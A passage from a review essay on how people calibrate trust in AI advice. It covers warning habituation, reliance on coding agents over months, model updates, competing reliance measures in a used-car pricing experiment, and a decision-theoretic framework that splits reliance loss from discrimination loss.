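High trust is a problem only if it exceeds what the AI's accuracy justifies. If an AI is right 95% of the time, giving trusting users reasons to doubt its answers will mostly cast doubt on correct ones. The drone rule avoids this by comparing the drone's accuracy with the user's, but the researchers had set the drone's accuracy themselves. A chatbot's developer usually doesn't know how accurate either the chatbot or the user is on a particular question.

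In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), sixteen engineers and scientists labelled photos with an image classifier that was right 80% of the time and asked for help when its confidence was low. One version took its confidence from the classifier's ordinary probabilities, and the other from a separate network trained to predict the classifier's mistakes. In the first round, which had eight participants, teams labelled 95% of photos correctly with the separate network and 90% without it. People also took over needlessly on about four photos out of 50 with the network, compared with nine without it.

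The researchers acknowledge that no known method can guarantee accurate self-assessment, especially in unfamiliar situations. Users most need a cue in those situations. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, instead trained an algorithm to learn from past decisions whose opinion to trust. Following the algorithm's advice would have raised scores by 10% to 38% on data from earlier experiments, but they did not test whether people would follow it.

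### When warnings become familiar

Habituation, the decline in a person's response to something they see repeatedly, is an old problem in computer security. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a 2016 paper by Anderson and colleagues on why the brain habituates to security warnings. Adaptive cues should interrupt less often than permanent warnings, which may help them stay effective.

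Paying less attention can be reasonable. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), a study of North Korean defectors in China, distinguishes "adaptive" habituation, in which people relax because they understand the danger better, from "erosive" habituation, in which they relax only because nothing bad has visibly happened. A chatbot user may likewise skip a warning because she has checked many similar answers, or because she hasn't noticed any errors. The second is a poor reason because an error she misses looks to her like a right answer. Researchers can't tell which reason people had just by counting how often they dismiss a warning.

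None of the experiments described so far measured how the effect of a confidence score, explanation, forcing function or disclaimer changed over weeks of use.

### Months of real use

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence on how reliance changes over months. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Over 207 days in 2025, the reviewers approved 30.5% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second. Among those with at least 20 reviews, approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last.

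The rise in approval could reflect complacency, but the study did not measure whether the approved code was good. The agents may have improved during those months, or reviewers may have learned which submissions deserved approval. Reviewers' comments became no less specific or varied, which gives little reason to think they had stopped reading. The rise was also not universal, as 28% of reviewers became less approving.

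Experienced users may also supervise an AI differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's analysis of its coding agent, experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each step but also interrupted it more often. A researcher who counted only approvals would see growing reliance and miss the interruptions. Anthropic cautions, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may simply have changed a default setting that required approval for every action.

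Other long-term studies measured attitudes. De Jong describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time even though they recognised its flaws. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that ratings of AI's reliability rose. Neither finding shows whether people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

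### When the model changes

What a user has learned about an AI can go out of date when its developer updates the model. Suppose she has seen 100 answers, 60 of them right, and the developer then replaces the model with one that is right 90% of the time. After 20 more answers, 18 of them right, applying Bayes' rule as if the AI's accuracy never changed gives an estimate of (60 + 18) ÷ 120, or 65%. If she knew about the update and gave the first 100 answers the weight of only ten, her estimate would be (6 + 18) ÷ 30, or 80%.

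An update can also make a user less accurate even when it makes the AI more accurate overall. Suppose a user asks equally often about two subjects. The old model is right 95% of the time on the first and 50% on the second, so she accepts its answers on the first and answers the second herself, with 80% accuracy. Overall, she is right 87.5% of the time. The new model is right 85% of the time on the first subject and 90% on the second, which raises its average from 72.5% to 87.5%. If she still relies on it only for the first subject, her overall accuracy falls to 82.5%.

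No experiment seems to have tested how people adjust after a real model update. Wang and Baiocchi restrict their method to algorithms that don't change during a trial. The closest evidence comes from sudden drops in reliability. When the drone became less reliable in the storm, for example, people without a cue barely changed their behaviour, even though the gauge showed the drop. A chatbot update may come with no visible sign. Developers could tell users which tasks the update affects, which would be more useful than announcing that the model is better. They would also need to retest any adaptive cues, because a rule that predicted the old model's mistakes may miss the new one's.

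## How the choice of measure changes the result

The task, the user and the length of use can all change an intervention's effect. Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions from the same experiment, depending on whether they measure how many decisions were correct, how often people followed the AI, or how much people say they trust it.

### One experiment, several verdicts

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars each judged whether the asking prices in 16 real listings were reasonable or too high. They saw photos, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right on 12 of the 16 each person saw.

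The model judged each car from the photos alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. All four groups of 60 saw the combined verdict. One group saw nothing more, one also saw the two separate verdicts, one also saw a short explanation, and one saw all three verdicts with an explanation for each.

| | Combined verdict only | With separate verdicts | With an explanation | With both |
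|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 66.9% |
| All advice followed | 64.9% | 70.0% | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 72.1% | 71.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56.3% | 63.8% | 60.0% | 64.6% |
| Gap between right and wrong advice followed | 11.5 points | 8.3 points | 11.8 points | 12.8 points |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

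The researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean the share of correct decisions, shown in the first row. By that measure, the richest interface was best, scoring 5.1 points higher than the simplest. A researcher who measured only overreliance would warn against the richest interface, because people accepted more wrong advice when they used it. One who used the ratio would conclude that the interface made no difference.

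A formula shows where the 5.1 points came from. Let p be the AI's accuracy, A the share of all advice followed, and g the gap between the shares of right and wrong advice followed. Then

share correct = p × A + (1 − p) × (1 − A) + 2p(1 − p) × g

The first two terms give the score of someone who follows the same amount of advice but chooses which advice to follow at random. The last term is what the user's judgment adds. Following more advice accounts for 4.6 of the 5.1 points. The slightly wider gap accounts for the other 0.5, which could easily be due to chance. Every group would have scored higher, at 75%, by accepting all the advice.

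The researchers also conclude that people accepted more advice without getting better at spotting errors. But they call the effect of explanations "more targeted", because acceptance of right advice clearly rose while the rise for wrong advice could have been due to chance. Each group made 720 decisions with right advice and only 240 with wrong advice, so a change in how often people accepted wrong advice was harder to detect. A direct test showed no measurable difference between the two effects.

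When the separate verdicts agreed with each other, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. Acceptance barely changed on listings where they conflicted. The researchers had made the AI equally accurate in both cases, so agreement was no sign that the verdict was right. Participants couldn't discover this because they never learned which verdicts were right. Agreement might have been a useful clue with another AI.

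### Why the measures disagree

An agreement rate includes agreement that has nothing to do with reliance. Suppose a user is right on 60% of two-option questions, an AI is right on 75%, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on 45% of questions and both wrong on 10%, so they will agree 55% of the time even if the user never looks at the AI's advice. Participants in the used-car experiment did not give an answer before seeing the advice, so its figures for advice followed include this kind of agreement.

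Researchers also differ on how to count mistakes that the user and the AI share from the start. Raees and Papangelis describe three conventions in the 22 papers they reviewed. Ten papers use a definition that counts such a mistake as overreliance. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which leaves it out. The remaining two use a scheme that classes it separately as "detrimental reliance".

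Final accuracy avoids this problem, but it depends on how good the AI is as well as on how well people judge its advice. Trust questionnaires use scales with no natural link to accuracy, so researchers can't say whether a rating of five out of seven is too high or too low for an AI that is right 75% of the time. Most questionnaires also measure trust in the system as a whole, so a user who gets better at rejecting its errors may have no reason to change her rating. In the medical experiment with first-person hedges, people agreed with the AI less and answered more accurately, but rated its trustworthiness about the same.

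### What three reviews found

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers and found that the most common test of calibration was whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. People can pass this test and still trust both systems too much. For example, someone might expect 80% accuracy from a system that is right 60% of the time, and 95% from one that is right 90% of the time. They would rank the two correctly but overestimate both.

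Some researchers instead correlated trust with reliability. Correlation has a similar flaw, because a user whose trust rises and falls twice as far as it should can still show a perfect correlation. Eighteen papers compared behaviour with an ideal. In one, participants looking for dangerous vehicles could check images themselves or hand them to an automated aid, and the researchers calculated how many images participants should hand over. Even this comparison does not measure trust directly, since people may delegate just to save effort.

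The review includes only two medical papers. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded many others because the interventions were designed to raise trust regardless of what the system could do.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covered 65 papers. About 40% measured trust by self-report, 26% by behaviour and 20% by both, while the rest had no user study. Definitions of appropriate trust also varied. Some papers defined it as a belief that matches the system's abilities, while one paper's definition amounts to the accuracy of people's final decisions.

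The papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also used different measures. Sixteen reported final accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance, eight underreliance and eight agreement with the AI. More papers reported overreliance than underreliance, although some may have measured underreliance through relative AI reliance.

The reviews judged the main interventions as follows.

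| | Wischnewski and colleagues | Mehrotra and colleagues | Raees and Papangelis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence or uncertainty information | Positive, but sometimes more work for users | Mostly positive | No effect |
| Explanations | Mixed | Mixed | No effect for examples or important features; positive for deductive explanations |
| Cognitive forcing | Positive | Less overreliance, but teams did worse than the AI alone | Positive |
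| Training beforehand | Mostly positive | Positive | Not listed |
| Making the system more human-like | More trust without good reason, or no effect | No clear help with calibration | Not listed |

Only Raees and Papangelis tally the results. They count seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect, with some studies counted more than once. The tally is a weak guide to what works because the factors they list as having negative effects include task difficulty and domain knowledge, which are not interventions, and they cite only one paper for their conclusion about showing uncertainty.

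All three reviews cite Buçinca and colleagues' meal-planning experiment. Two count it as a success for cognitive forcing, while Mehrotra and colleagues add that people with the AI did worse than the AI alone. Wischnewski and colleagues also list Zhang and colleagues' income experiment among studies where confidence information improved both calibration and performance, although the confidence scores did not make people's decisions more accurate.

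Interventions with the same name can present different information. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, point out that "confidence" in the income experiment referred to the AI's past performance. In an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, it referred to how closely the current case matched the system's training data. A reviewer who groups the two studies together combines results about different kinds of information.

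### Separating two kinds of loss

In some experiments where people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, most of the lost accuracy comes from overreliance, even though the result seems to show that people follow the AI too little. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this contradiction arises because the usual definition of reliance combines two problems: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and following it on the wrong cases.

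One framework defines a user's reliance level as the share of her disagreements with the AI in which she follows its advice. It then compares her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it. The ideal decision-maker does not know the right answers, so even she sometimes follows wrong advice. The framework therefore counts a user as overrelying only if she follows the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would.

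The calculation uses four average scores:

- R₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following the user's own answers, whichever is better.
- R is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- Rₘ is the best possible score for someone with the user's reliance level.
- B is the user's actual score.

The most that combining the two sets of answers can add is Δ = R − R₀. The two losses are shares of this amount:

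reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ Δ

Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions. The available information favours the AI on 60 of them, and the AI is right on 54 of those. The information favours the user on the other 40, and the AI is right on only 12 of those. The user follows the AI on 80 questions, 50 from the first group and 30 from the second, chosen at random within each group.

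| | Correct on the first 60 | Correct on the other 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI (R₀) | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Ideal decision-maker (R) | 54 | 28 | 82 |
| Best choice of 80 cases to follow (Rₘ) | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| The user (B) | 46 | 16 | 62 |

Combining the two sets of answers could add 16 correct answers. The user's reliance loss is 8 ÷ 16, or 50%, and her discrimination loss is 12 ÷ 16, or 75%. The total exceeds 100% because she did worse than if she had always followed the AI. Guo and colleagues suggest different remedies for the two losses. A user who misjudges the AI's overall accuracy may need to see its test results, while one who fails to use the information about each case may need a clearer display, a cognitive forcing function or a better incentive.

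Measuring losses in points also shows when a wrong reliance level matters. If the user and the AI are about equally likely to be right on every question, it makes little difference how often she follows the AI, but counting her departures from the ideal would make the problem look serious.

However, the two losses don't always show what caused them. If the user accepted every answer, she would score 66, and the formulas would attribute her entire loss to her reliance level. But if she can't tell the two groups of questions apart, accepting everything is the best she can do. Persuading her to follow the AI only 60% of the time, as the ideal decision-maker does, would lower her expected score to about 53 unless she first got help telling the groups apart.

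### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Benk and Sokol, who give the example of a hiker hurt after following correct advice, argue that better formulas would not make trust calibration a sound general goal. They distinguish "small-world" decisions, where a person knows the options, possible outcomes and goals, from "large-world" decisions, where the person does not. Following an AI means delegating a choice, and in a large-world decision it may be wiser to wait, ask someone else or reconsider the goal. The AI may also change what the user wants, which changes the standard for judging its advice.

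Benk and Sokol regard Guo and colleagues' framework as sound only once someone has settled what the decision is about. They have a similar complaint about *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024). As Benk and Sokol describe it, that paper shows that experiments often leave the decision problem underspecified, and would treat studies as mainly descriptive if they don't formally define what participants stand to gain. Benk and Sokol agree that many problems are underspecified, but object that this standard would exclude the decisions of most interest.

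In the used-car experiment, participants judged only whether a price was reasonable, while a real buyer has to decide whether to buy that car, keep looking or do without a car.

But large-world decisions usually contain small-world questions. The hiker needed to know which path was shorter, which had shelter and when the storm would arrive. An AI can be right or wrong about each of these, and a hiker who can't spot its errors will find it harder to weigh her options. Benk and Sokol would rather judge how people structure a decision and choose a strategy, but this needs a standard for doing those things well, and they admit that people find it hard to call a decision good when it ends badly. Their objection is therefore better read as a limit on what experiments can claim than as a reason to stop measuring calibration.

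### What a study should report

To compare one experiment with another, a reader needs to know:

- how often people followed right advice and wrong advice, as separate rates, with the number of decisions behind each
- how accurate the AI was on the questions used, and how accurate people were without it
- whether people answered before seeing the advice, and how the researchers counted cases where they already agreed with it
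- whether the intervention changed the gap between the two rates, tested directly
- what participants knew about the AI's accuracy, whether they got feedback, and what they earned for a right answer
- which measure the researchers chose as their main one before collecting data

If a study also measures trust, it should include a question whose answer can be compared with the AI's accuracy, such as how many of the AI's next ten answers the user expects to be right. A standard questionnaire can supplement this question but not replace it.

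The two rates are the most useful items on the list because they let readers estimate the interface's effect with a different AI. If people responded as they did in the used-car experiment, the richest interface would add about eight correct decisions per hundred with an AI that was right 90% of the time. It would add fewer than one if the AI was right half the time, and reduce the number by about four if the AI was right a quarter of the time.
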